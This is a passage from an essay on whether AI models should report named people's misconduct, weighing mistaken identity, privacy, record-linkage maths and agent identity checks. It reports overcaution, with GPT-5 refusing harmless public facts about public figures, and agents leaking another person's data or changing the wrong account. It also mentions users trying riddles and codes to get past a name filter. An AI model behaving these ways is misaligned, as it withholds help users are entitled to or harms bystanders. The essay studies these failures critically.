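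None of the rule's examples involves misconduct. The paediatrician is not a public figure in the usual sense, but medical boards publish their orders so that patients can find them. The example about estate agents suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard a professional's working life as private. It may not extend to a doctor's suspension, though, because estate agents want people to find their phone numbers and doctors don't advertise their suspensions. A model could follow the rule whether it answered the mother or refused.

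The rule does not mention mistaken identity. The document's overview comes closest, listing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, alongside a wrong dose of medication. Accusing the paediatrician of the surgeon's offence would be such an error. OpenAI's suggested remedies include avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. So OpenAI wants its models to refuse when a fact is private, but mainly to be more careful when a fact may be wrong.

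OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He disliked that OpenAI, in explaining the purpose of its strictest rules, now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information" and breaking the law. If anything, privacy has become a more prominent reason for refusing.

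### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, generally favors good judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation. It says firm rules make the most sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a rule.

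The first two could support a ban on discussing named people's misconduct. A false accusation can get someone fired, and Li and Shi found that models are poor judges of which people they know about. But Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule could change its broader behavior. A model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Training a model to refuse every question about Dr. Miller might have the same effect.

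Anthropic also has a usage policy, which binds its customers. The September 2025 version forbids them to violate people's privacy, for example by sharing personal information without consent. Google's policy for its generative AI products prohibits using personal data without legally required consent. Both passages address data that someone should not have shared at all, and neither covers public records attributed to the wrong person.

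### What models do in practice

AI models do not always follow their developers' published rules. The German news site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully comply with the October 2026 version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says such gaps can arise because training lags behind a revision or can't cover every unusual case, or because a model applies what it learned in ways nobody intended.

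One such gap may have appeared in a test of search agents, which are models that search the web over many steps. In *TOOLSMITH*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several models questions about images. Some questions concerned a real person, such as who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked. GPT-5 declined to answer these questions even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. The researchers attributed this to training under privacy and identification policies, and they scored every refusal as a wrong answer.

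They give no refusal rate, but they think refusals partly explain why GPT-5 scored below smaller open models on some tests. On three sets of questions, search and image tools raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, from 32.9% to 55.5%, but raised GPT-5's only from 50.5% to 51.8%. Refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.0% with the tools on the set that asks about things like species and landmarks, where privacy should seldom come up.

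Identifying a stranger from a photograph is also more dangerous than answering a question about a name, since it would let anyone find out who they had just passed in the street. A developer might sensibly refuse all requests to identify people from photographs. Refusing to give a well-known researcher's university is harder to defend, and OpenAI's own rule on public figures seems to allow a model to give it. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, and none of the questions was about misconduct, so the result shows only that a privacy policy can lead a model to withhold harmless facts.

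### Filters that block a name

Developers can also enforce silence with software outside the model that stops any answer containing a certain name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It would begin a sentence, break off before or during the name and show an error message. Users tried to get around the block with riddles and codes, with little success. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write it again.

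Users found several other blocked names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, both of whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of misconduct the year before. The filter was probably a response to those accusations. It would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating them, but it also stopped ChatGPT from correctly describing Hood as a whistleblower.

A filter of this kind affects everyone who shares the blocked name. OpenAI never said which David Mayer its tool had flagged, and there were several candidates. Many people online suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist from the banking family, had arranged for his name to be removed. He denied asking for this. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had trouble with American security checks because a wanted Chechen militant had used the name as an alias. There is no evidence that the filter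 was meant for either man, but it prevented ChatGPT from discussing either of them.

In record linkage terms, a name filter makes a false match whenever it blocks an answer about a namesake. If a woman called Maria Rodriguez complained and a developer blocked her name, the filter would also affect the other 12,552 registered voters whom Pettigrew and Komisarchik counted under that name. Adding details to the question doesn't help, because the filter checks only the name. A teacher with a pupil called Maria Rodriguez could not get the model to sort a class list that included her.

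The filter also misses matches. A block on "Jeffery Battle" would let through "Jeffrey Battle", which is the convicted man's spelling but which a careless user might type when asking about the other man. A false story about Hood could still appear if it called him "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta suggests that blocking a name in one product can leave false claims in another. Before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI model had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint, Meta responded by blocking his name in written answers, but its voice feature kept making false claims about him. Meta settled the case that August, so no court tested the allegation. If it is accurate, the block left the false association in the underlying model.

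A filter is at least quick. Retraining a model takes time and may not remove the error, and someone whom a chatbot calls a murderer needs the accusation to stop today. For a rare name, a temporary block may be the least bad option. Blocking a common name does much more harm to namesakes, so a developer could instead block the false claim only where it appears with the complainant's town or profession.

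### The argument for silence, step by step

A broader policy of silence would cover everyone, not only people who complain. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. Given only a name, a model cannot know which person the user means.
2. A false accusation does grave harm that is hard to undo.
3. Users can look for the answer elsewhere, so silence costs them little.

If all three hold, a model should not discuss the misconduct of any named person. Each is partly true.

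### Whose record it is

The model can't tell from "Dr. John Miller" which doctor the mother means, but it can still give a useful answer. It could reply that a medical board in another state suspended a surgeon of that name in 2014, and that it can't tell whether he is her doctor. This is true whichever Dr. Miller she has in mind. Writing it requires knowing only whom the record is about, and that information is in the board's order.

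So the premise counts against the sentence "Dr. Miller lost his licence in 2014" but not against a sentence that identifies the surgeon. It is a stronger reason for silence when the source doesn't identify anyone. If a court file contains only a name, both the person the user means and the person in the record are unidentified, so it is sensible for the model to leave the file out of its answer.

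A defender of silence can reply that people ignore such distinctions. Sergio Ramirez's car dealer had a report with the birth dates of both suspected matches and still took him for a terrorist. But the dealer had far more to lose by selling to the wrong man than by turning an innocent one away. The mother has no such reason to assume the worst, because if she drops a good paediatrician by mistake, she has to find another. A landlord with twenty applicants is more like the dealer and loses little by turning one away, so a careful sentence may protect the paediatrician better than it protects a tenant.

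The premise also works well for unrequested accusations, such as those against Ashley MacIsaac and Jeffery Battle. Someone looking for a musician's biography loses little if the model leaves out a crime it can't confidently attribute to that musician.

### False accusations against missed warnings

Much of the harm from a false accusation is hard to reverse. One participant in the New Jersey study of background checks lost two jobs, the second because of a namesake's conviction. A chatbot's mistake may be even harder to undo because the person accused may never hear of it.

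The harm from a missed warning can also be irreversible. If an impaired surgeon injures a patient, learning about the surgeon's record afterwards won't undo the operation. Because both false accusations and silence can do harm, the choice between speaking and staying silent depends on how many of a model's accusations are false and how much worse it is to make a false accusation than to withhold a true one.

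Let φ be the share of a model's reports of misconduct that are false. Suppose that each false report does harm H, and that each true report prevents harm B. Answering is better than silence on average if

(1 − φ)B > φH,

or, put differently, if H/B is less than (1 − φ)/φ. The table gives this break-even ratio for the low and high estimates of how often a model with web search would accuse the wrong doctor, and for the flags in the Florida study, before and after clerks reviewed them.

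| Reports | Share that are false | Silence is better if a false report is worse than a missed one by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Model, low estimate | 0.3% | About 300 times |
| Florida flags after review | 2.5% | 39 times |
| Florida flags before review | 50% | 1 time (equally bad) |
| Model, high estimate | 65% | 0.5 times (half as bad) |

Under the high estimate, a model should stay silent even if a false accusation does only slightly more than half as much harm as a missed warning. Under the low estimate, silence is very hard to justify. In Florida, the clerks' review raised the break-even ratio from 1 to 39, so rechecking the matches could change the right policy even if everyone's view of the harm of a false accusation stayed the same.

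There is no agreed value for H/B. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. With a ratio of 10, silence would be right when more than about 9% of reports were false. But Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, where the state can wait for more evidence, whereas the mother has an appointment next week. The ratio may also differ by question. A wrong answer about a tenant could leave him homeless, while a landlord who misses an old eviction might lose some rent.

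True reports of misconduct are more useful when past misconduct predicts future misconduct, as it does among American financial advisers. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru published a study of about 1.2 million advisers, based on the records behind the BrokerCheck register. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many advisers who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found work at other firms in the industry. Customers who check the register can therefore avoid a good deal of risk, even if a firm has accepted that risk by hiring the adviser.

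Misconduct was also more common at firms whose customers were older or less educated. These customers may be the least likely to know that the register exists, so they may gain the most from a model that consults it. The study shows that the records contain useful information, but it doesn't show that people who look up their advisers lose less money, and financial advisers may differ from doctors.

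### Where people look instead

A patient can search a medical board's website for free, so a chatbot's refusal doesn't keep the record secret. But a patient who asks a chatbot whether Dr. Miller has been in trouble may not know that boards publish their orders, or that a doctor who has moved may have a record in another state. If the chatbot refuses without mentioning the board, the patient may stop there, or try an ordinary search and find a page about the surgeon.

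Some of the alternatives are much worse than a careful model, including people-search services like the one that performed badly in the New Jersey study. A user might also ask a less cautious chatbot the same question. Nobody seems to have measured where people go after a refusal, so it is unclear how often they turn to these alternatives.

People's ability to look elsewhere also weakens the case for silence, because they can make the same mistake on their own. If the mother goes to the wrong state's licence search, finds the surgeon and takes him for her son's doctor, the model's refusal has not protected the paediatrician. Suppose half the people who would have received a true warning from the model find it anyway, and half of those who would have received a false one make the same mistake themselves. Silence then does half as much harm and half as much good, so the break-even ratios in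 the table stay the same. The availability of other sources favours silence only if people are more likely to find a true record on their own than to make a false match. That may be so with a medical board's search page, which lists every John Miller the board has licensed, but it probably isn't with a people-search website.

A model that declines to answer can avoid most of these problems, with little effort and without accusing anyone, by naming the right register and linking to it. For a user with the time and confidence to search, this may be almost as good as an answer. But the user then has to tell apart the people who share the name, and a model that could read the register might do that more reliably.

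### When a refusal gives the answer away

Silence is neutral only if it is consistent. If a model told users when it found no discipline against a doctor but refused to comment when it found some, users would soon learn what a refusal meant. The paediatrician would suffer for the surgeon's record just as if the model had accused him, and he would find it harder to object because there would be no false statement to dispute. The rumours about David Mayer de Rothschild show how readily people draw conclusions from silence.

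To avoid this, the model would have to refuse questions about doctors with clean records too, so it could not clear anyone. When pharmacies confused Dr. Andre Celestin with a dead surgeon, a patient who asked a silent model whether he had lost his licence would have learned nothing. A model that read his entry in the Florida register could have told her that his licence was active and that the fraud conviction behind the rumour was someone else's.

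A policy of silence is supposed to protect people who share a name with someone who has been disciplined, but these people also most need somebody to explain the difference. Silence keeps a model from misidentifying the paediatrician, but the search results that would mislead a careless model will also mislead a patient or an employer who looks up the name.

Consistent silence does help other innocent people. Some face no accusation except one that the model made up or took from an obscure page nobody else would find, so they have no rumour to dispel. A refusal is better for them than any answer that risks a mistake.

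### What privacy would still require

If a model always matched records to the right person, mistaken identity would no longer be a reason for silence, but the privacy argument would still hold, and some privacy harms would get worse. For example, a man with a common name and an old conviction currently has some protection because a stranger who finds the record can't be sure it is his, and such a model would remove that doubt.

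Many legal systems limit how long a conviction can be held against someone. In Britain, most people with shorter sentences no longer have to tell an ordinary employer about a conviction after a set period. In 2018 the High Court in London ruled on two businessmen who wanted Google to remove links about their old convictions from searches for their names. Nobody disputed that the links were about them. One man won because he had accepted his guilt and the judge saw little risk that he would offend again. The other lost because he had received a longer sentence, was still in business and had shown no remorse, and the judge decided that people dealing with him could still use the information.

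American law also protects old records, though less. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally stops screening companies from reporting arrests more than seven years old, except for well-paid jobs, but it sets no such limit for convictions. Courts in many states can also seal or expunge a record. James Keene had his drug conviction expunged, but a model that mentioned it would still have identified him correctly. As Accurso notes, some data companies go on reporting expunged charges, so a model could easily find one on the web with no sign that a court had ordered its removal.

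Privacy therefore justifies silence in different cases from mistaken identity. The risk of mistaken identity is a reason for caution about common names and poorly identified records, whatever the offence, but a licence number can settle who the person is. Old, sealed or irrelevant records still raise privacy concerns when the name is rare or the person's identity is certain. For example, a model has little reason to tell a curious neighbour about an arrest that never led to a charge, even if a full birth date and a photograph confirm who was arrested.

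The privacy argument is weak for the mother's question. A licensing board disciplines doctors to protect patients, and it publishes its orders to warn them. If the surgeon were still suspended, the board would want a patient with an appointment to know. His suspension was in 2014, and if he has practised safely since, he could fairly object to a model that mentioned it whenever anyone asked where he trained. But the board has chosen to keep the order on its website, where a patient who asks directly about discipline can find it.

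## Checking identity before answering

A model that does answer questions about misconduct needs a way to tell whether a record concerns the person the user has in mind. Since the 1960s, statisticians have had a method for calculating how strongly each matching detail supports a match. The result can help the model decide whether to answer, ask a question or leave the record out.

### Multiplying the odds

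*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out a method for deciding whether two records refer to the same person. Each pair of records is classed as a link, a non-link or, if the evidence is too weak to decide, a possible link.

Every identifier has two probabilities, m and u. The chance that it agrees when both records belong to the same person is m, which is usually a little below 1 because people move and clerks mistype. The chance that it agrees when the records belong to different people is u. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below 1. The online tutorial *m and u values* gives the example of month of birth, where agreement multiplies the odds by about 11.9.

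Suppose a patient asks about her surgeon, Dr. John Miller, and the model finds a medical board's order against a doctor of that name. A register lists a million doctors, and the order concerns one of them. Before the model compares any details, each doctor is equally likely to be that one, so the odds that it is her surgeon start at about 1 to a million. The values of m and u below are invented.

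| Identifier that agrees | m | u | Multiplies the odds by | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 1/20,000 | 19,000 | 2% |
| State | 0.9 | 1/25 | 22.5 | 30% |
| Graduation year | 0.95 | 1/40 | 38 | 94% |

A matching name raises the odds of a correct match to 0.019 to 1. Adding the state raises them to 0.43 to 1, and adding the graduation year raises them to 16 to 1. A matching licence number is enough to establish identity. Even if clerical errors gave a stranger the same number once in 100,000 times, a matching name, state and licence number would make the odds more than 40,000 to 1.

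With these figures, about 50 doctors in the register share the name. If only five did, the name and state alone would give 81%, and the graduation year would raise that to more than 99%. The earlier formula for namesakes is the special case in which every m is 1, meaning the right person's details always agree.

Details that don't match are also evidence. The paediatrician has the same name as the surgeon but a different state and specialty. If one doctor in ten has a given specialty, and records of the same doctor agree on specialty 95% of the time, the probability that the surgeon's order is about the paediatrician is roughly 1 in 9,000.

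Software can estimate m and u from the files, without examples of correct matches. It can also give partial credit for names that nearly agree, usually by comparing their letters. With this method, Dasanaike (2026) notes in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 out of 1, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50. A language model is likely to recognize Bob as short for Robert, although the older programs handled nicknames about as well in Dasanaike's tests.

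One of those tests resembles the paediatrician's situation. Dasanaike took 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address and looked for each of them in a file of a million voters, using only full name and birth year. He removed the correct record for 400 of them, so any link for those 400 would be to a stranger. Two programs built on Fellegi and Sunter's method wrongly linked 1.8% and 8.8% of the 400, and a program that had GPT-5.2 judge possible pairs wrongly linked 1.0%. When a model searches a list of disciplined doctors for one with a clean record, there is likewise no correct record to find. The fivefold difference between two programs using the same basic method suggests that software details, including the cutoff for a match, matter a good deal.

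### When multiplying misleads

The multiplication is valid only if two different people who match on one identifier are no more likely to match on another, and in practice they often are. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, points out that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than other strangers to share a surname, because names vary by ethnicity. Treating the full name as one identifier, as in the table, avoids that problem, but namesakes also tend to be close in age and to come from the same regions. If John Millers are twice as likely as doctors in general to share a state, and twice as likely to share a graduation year, the probability in the example falls from 94% to 80%.

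Some matching details add no evidence that a source is about the right person. If the town matches, the state must match too. A second website that copied the graduation year from the first is not new evidence. If the model searched for "John Miller Ohio", the results will tend to mention Ohio whoever they are about.

Disagreements can overlap in the same way. A doctor who moves to another state changes his address, phone number and employer. A model that counted these as three separate reasons to reject a match could reject a record that is really his.

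### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the record is about the right person, B the benefit of a correct accusation and C the harm of a wrong one. Answering is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and silence is worth nothing, so a model should answer if

p > C / (B + C).

This applies the earlier comparison, made for a general policy of silence, to a single answer. If a wrong accusation does 10 times as much harm as a right one does good, the answer needs a 91% chance of being right, and the surgeon's 94% is enough. If it does 20 times as much harm, the answer needs about 95%, and 94% is slightly too low.

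The model then needs one more identifier. Suppose the order describes the suspended doctor as a surgeon. If the patient's doctor is also a surgeon, the probability that they are the same person rises to 99.4%, using the same figures for specialty as before. With C at 20 times B, answering at 94% would lose about 0.22B on average. Asking the patient for her doctor's specialty, and answering only if it matches, would gain about 0.78B, minus the value of the time and patience the question takes. So when the model can ask a question, the rule shouldn't be read as a choice between answering and staying silent.

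Fellegi and Sunter's "possible link" has the same purpose. *Record Linkage* (Lahiri and Law, 2015) explains that their method sets an upper and a lower cutoff and sends pairs of records that score between them to a person for review. For any chosen rates of false and missed links, it sends as few pairs to review as possible. In a conversation, the user can often supply the missing detail in a few seconds, much less time than a clerk would need to review a pair.

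A model should check identity just as carefully when the news about someone is good. If a patient of the suspended surgeon asks about him and the model reads the paediatrician's entry by mistake, it will tell her that her doctor has a clean record, and the harm will fall on her.

### A procedure

For the mother's question, the check could go as follows.

1. **Ask who is meant.** She gave only a name, so the model asks where the doctor works and what kind of doctor he is. She can answer both without looking anything up.
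2. **Go to the original register.** The model finds the paediatrician's entry on the medical board's website, takes his licence number from it and looks for orders under that number. A news story may help it find an order, but the order itself is better evidence of whom the board disciplined.
3. **Compare the identifiers.** The surgeon's order names another state and another specialty. The model counts these against a match and doesn't stop at the matching name.
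4. **Search for namesakes.** The model checks whether another John Miller fits the record as well as this one does. In the example with a million doctors, an average of 0.05 others would share the name, state and graduation year. A complete register can replace that average with an actual count.
5. **Answer, ask again or describe the record.** If the match clears the bar, the model answers and gives the identifiers it relied on. If it doesn't, the model asks for another detail or, in some cases, describes the record and lets the user finish the match.

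A doctor may hold licences in several states, so the mother's model should also look for orders elsewhere and check them against his school and graduation year.

The search for namesakes is easy to skip, because a search that returns one plausible person seems to have worked. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one task, a user asked an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and there were two reservations under that name. The researchers varied what the search showed and counted how often agents went ahead without asking. The table gives the results for 16 tasks of this kind. The newer models in the table are one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

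| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newer models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Newer models are much more careful when they see evidence that a second person exists, but otherwise they behave as if there were only one. More capable models can't fix this by reasoning harder, because nothing they have read shows whether there is one match or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches look the same in both cases, it will act equally often in each before asking a question. They also examined the tools agents use to look up records. Among those that limit the number of results, about two in five gave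 no sign that more existed, though nearly all of these showed at least ten.

They then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop. When the lookup returned the second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth. An agent might be more or less careful with an accusation than with an account change, but attaching the surgeon's order to the paediatrician would be the same error.

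The question an agent asks also matters. The two newer models made 14 wrong changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten came after the user gave an answer that didn't distinguish the two customers, and none came after an answer that did. If both John Millers practise in Ohio, asking the mother for the specialty can help, but asking for the state can't.

A model can also show the candidates it rejected. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a knowledge base built by a language model. Readers can see how the model distinguished each entry from others with the same name, such as the Hyde Park in London from other Hyde Parks. A similar list for Dr. Miller would show the mother that the model had found the surgeon and ruled him out.

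### Letting the user finish the match

Describing a possible match is risky because people act on possible matches, as Sergio Ramirez's car dealer did. The risk remains even if the model states only what the record says, adds the state and specialty, and leaves the user to decide.

The decision rule can show how much this matters. Suppose the record is about somebody else, and let r be the share of readers who nevertheless take it to be about the person they asked about. Assume that a reader who makes this mistake does the full harm C, and that every reader of a correct description gets the full benefit B. Describing the record is then better than silence if

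r < pB / ((1 − p)C).

The table applies this to the surgeon's order, with C again 20 times B.

| Identifiers that agree | Probability of a match | Describing is better if fewer readers than this get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 2% | 0.1% |
| Name and state | 30% | 2% |
| Name, state and graduation year | 94% | 81% |

With only a name, the description is worse than silence if even one reader in a thousand ignores the caveats. With a name and state, the limit is about 2% of readers, and even the Florida clerks, whose job was to compare such details, let 2.4% of the false matches stand. At 94%, the description would do more good than harm even if most readers ignored the caveats.

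These limits are probably too strict for a patient. A mother who wrongly suspects her son's doctor may check the board's website or ask at the clinic before acting, and then the harm is much smaller than C. If a mistaken reader did a tenth of the harm, the limits for the first two rows would rise to about 1% and 21%.

A model that has only a name should ask which person the user means before it describes anyone's record. Describing the record first works best when little doubt remains, or when the record contains a detail that the user can immediately compare with what they know. If the model has already established that the record belongs to somebody else, it usually has no reason to mention it. An exception is when the user has heard a rumour, as Dr. Andre Celestin's patients had, because naming the other person is then the quickest way to clear the one they asked about.

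### How well models match people

Several recent systems carry out parts of this procedure. *mimeo*, the tool that compiles an expert's published work, rightly waits for the user to choose a person when a name is ambiguous, but its tests don't measure how often it detects the ambiguity. It also searches only for notable people, so it could miss a paediatrician whose namesake was in the news.

Models can be confidently wrong even when they have good evidence. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) looked for people who might appear twice in a database of transport researchers. He gave two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, 372 pairs of entries that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. For each pair, the models saw the names, journals, three paper titles and shared co-authors, and could answer "same", "different" or "unsure".

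Both models answered "same" with a confidence of at least 0.8 for seven pairs. Choi's manual review confirmed six. The seventh merged Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, who have clearly different first names but some of the same co-authors. Choi attributes the mistake to those shared co-authors. Every pair in the test had co-authors in common, so this was no reason to favor "same" for this pair over any other. The second model didn't catch the mistake because the same clue misled it too.

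One error in seven would be far too many for accusations of misconduct, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. Haiku was unsure about 285 of the 372 pairs, while Sonnet was unsure about only 111. Telling models to answer only when they are sure may therefore lead them to behave very differently from each other.

In an audit by Dasanaike, a model withheld judgement more usefully. His software had matched names of people, organisations and places in other languages to English names, and he asked an AI agent to check 100 of these matches. Half came from the quarter the software was least confident about. The agent left 31 undecided, mostly obscure names and names shared by several people or places. It was right about 64 of the 69 it decided. Most of its errors involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name, and Dasanaike thinks it should have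 withheld a verdict on those too. When the audit was repeated, 89% of the matches received the same verdict.

The best of these results comes from a system that combines a language model's reading of the records with data on co-authors and citations. *LEAD* (Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues, 2025) matched the career records of Italian academics to profiles in Scopus, a database of publications. The system was 95.7% accurate on 606 deliberately hard cases, including people with the same name at the same university, often in related fields. The errors include missed matches as well as false ones, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the links were wrong. The best single source of evidence was the overlap in what the papers cited, which a computer can count without a language model.

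All these tests used public figures, researchers, organisations or places, and none involved misconduct. A family doctor may have almost none of the papers and co-authors that help identify a researcher. But a doctor has a licence number, which is better evidence of identity than any number of co-authors, and looking it up is easier than the tasks these models were given. The results suggest that models can do most of the comparing if a fixed rule, rather than the model's confidence, determines when a match is good enough.

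### Wikipedia's practice

Wikipedia's policy on living people is stricter than this procedure in some respects. Editors must immediately remove contentious claims about a living person that have no source or a poor one. They may not use court records or other public documents to support claims about a living person. If someone is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them. When several people share a name, an article about one of them often has a note at the top pointing to the others.

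The rule on public documents seems to conflict with the advice to go to the original register. An editor who found the order against Dr. Miller couldn't cite it by itself and would have to wait for a newspaper or book to report it. This can help because a reporter may already have confirmed which man the board suspended. A volunteer reading a court file that contains only a name could easily get this wrong, and everyone who looked him up would see the mistake.

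Wikipedia's rule is a better guide to general biographies, where nobody has asked about wrongdoing, than to the mother's question. She has asked about one doctor for a particular reason, and the board's order carries a licence number that the model can check. If the model waited for press coverage, it could tell her nothing about most disciplined doctors.

### The privacy cost of checking

Checking identity requires personal data. The user has to say more about the doctor, and the model has to read about his namesakes, who have nothing to do with the question. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes an agent at a simulated bank that had to check the status of Sarah Kim's loan application. Its search also reached a file on other applicants, where it read that one of them, Omar Hassan, had an unclear immigration status. The agent left this out of its answer about Kim, but named Hassan when later asked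 whether any applicant had such a problem.

Being able to tell people apart also helps to track them down. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on real people, removed the names and told models to identify the speakers. With web search, the five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. These people had all written about themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages, so they were easier to find than most. Even so, a model that can do this could help a stalker confirm that a Dr. Miller in another town is the person he is looking for.

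The model can partly solve this by using personal details without revealing them. It can ask the mother where her doctor works, since she already knows. It needn't tell her anything about him that she didn't ask for, and it can distinguish the two doctors by state, specialty and licence number, leaving out home addresses and birth dates.

Instructing the model may not be enough to enforce this. In one set of tests by Wen and Li, telling models to protect privacy cut the share of people they identified from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it. It could still reveal the name later, as the agent at the bank did with Hassan's immigration status.

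Software that controls the lookup is more dependable. In the simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of handling two customers with the same name. The figures below are for simulated users who could give their street address.

| What the agent could see | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Every matching customer | 4% | 30% |
| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 8%, and named the street in 64% |
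| Nobody, until the user gave a street that matched | 0% | 0% |

Partly hiding the address led agents to read out both streets and ask which was right. The last version did the comparison itself and returned an account only if the street matched. The zeros follow from that design, so the completion rate is more informative. Agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had the name. The federal list of people barred from health programmes similarly confirms a social security number without displaying it.

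Such a check still helps anyone who already knows the detail, so Zhao and colleagues advise combining it with a way of confirming who is asking. This hardly matters for a medical board's register, which the board publishes for everyone. It matters much more for court files and people-search websites, where the loss of privacy may be a good reason not to run the check at all.

### When the identifiers are missing

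Most people have no licence number. If a landlord asks about an applicant, the model may find a court file that matches the applicant's name and year of birth. In a city of a million adults, where 1 in 20,000 share the name and birth years are spread over sixty years, the chance that the file is about the applicant is about 52%. Matching a full birth date would raise this to 99.7%, but courts often remove it from files, and the landlord may not include it in the question.

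The model then rightly says nothing about that record. This is narrower than a rule against discussing misconduct, because the model stays silent only where the evidence of identity is weak. But it treats people unequally. Fewer details are enough to identify someone with a rare name, so a model will report his true record more often than that of a man called John Miller. The alternative is worse, because it would mean more false accusations against people with common names.

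### Accusations that are true of nobody

Comparing identifiers can't detect a fabricated accusation, because a model that invents a suspension can also invent an order with the right state, graduation year and licence number. Every detail would agree, and the formula would give a near-certain match to a document that doesn't exist.

The comparison therefore has to use a document that software has retrieved from the register, not the model's account of one. *mimeo* protects quotations in a similar way, by searching for each one in the saved source and deleting any it can't find. In a test without this step, two of 36 quotations were invented, both attributed to living people. With it, none of 34 was invented, but one was still credited to the wrong source. As *mimeo* acknowledges, finding the words in a source doesn't prove that the source is about the right person, so the model still has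 to compare the identifiers.
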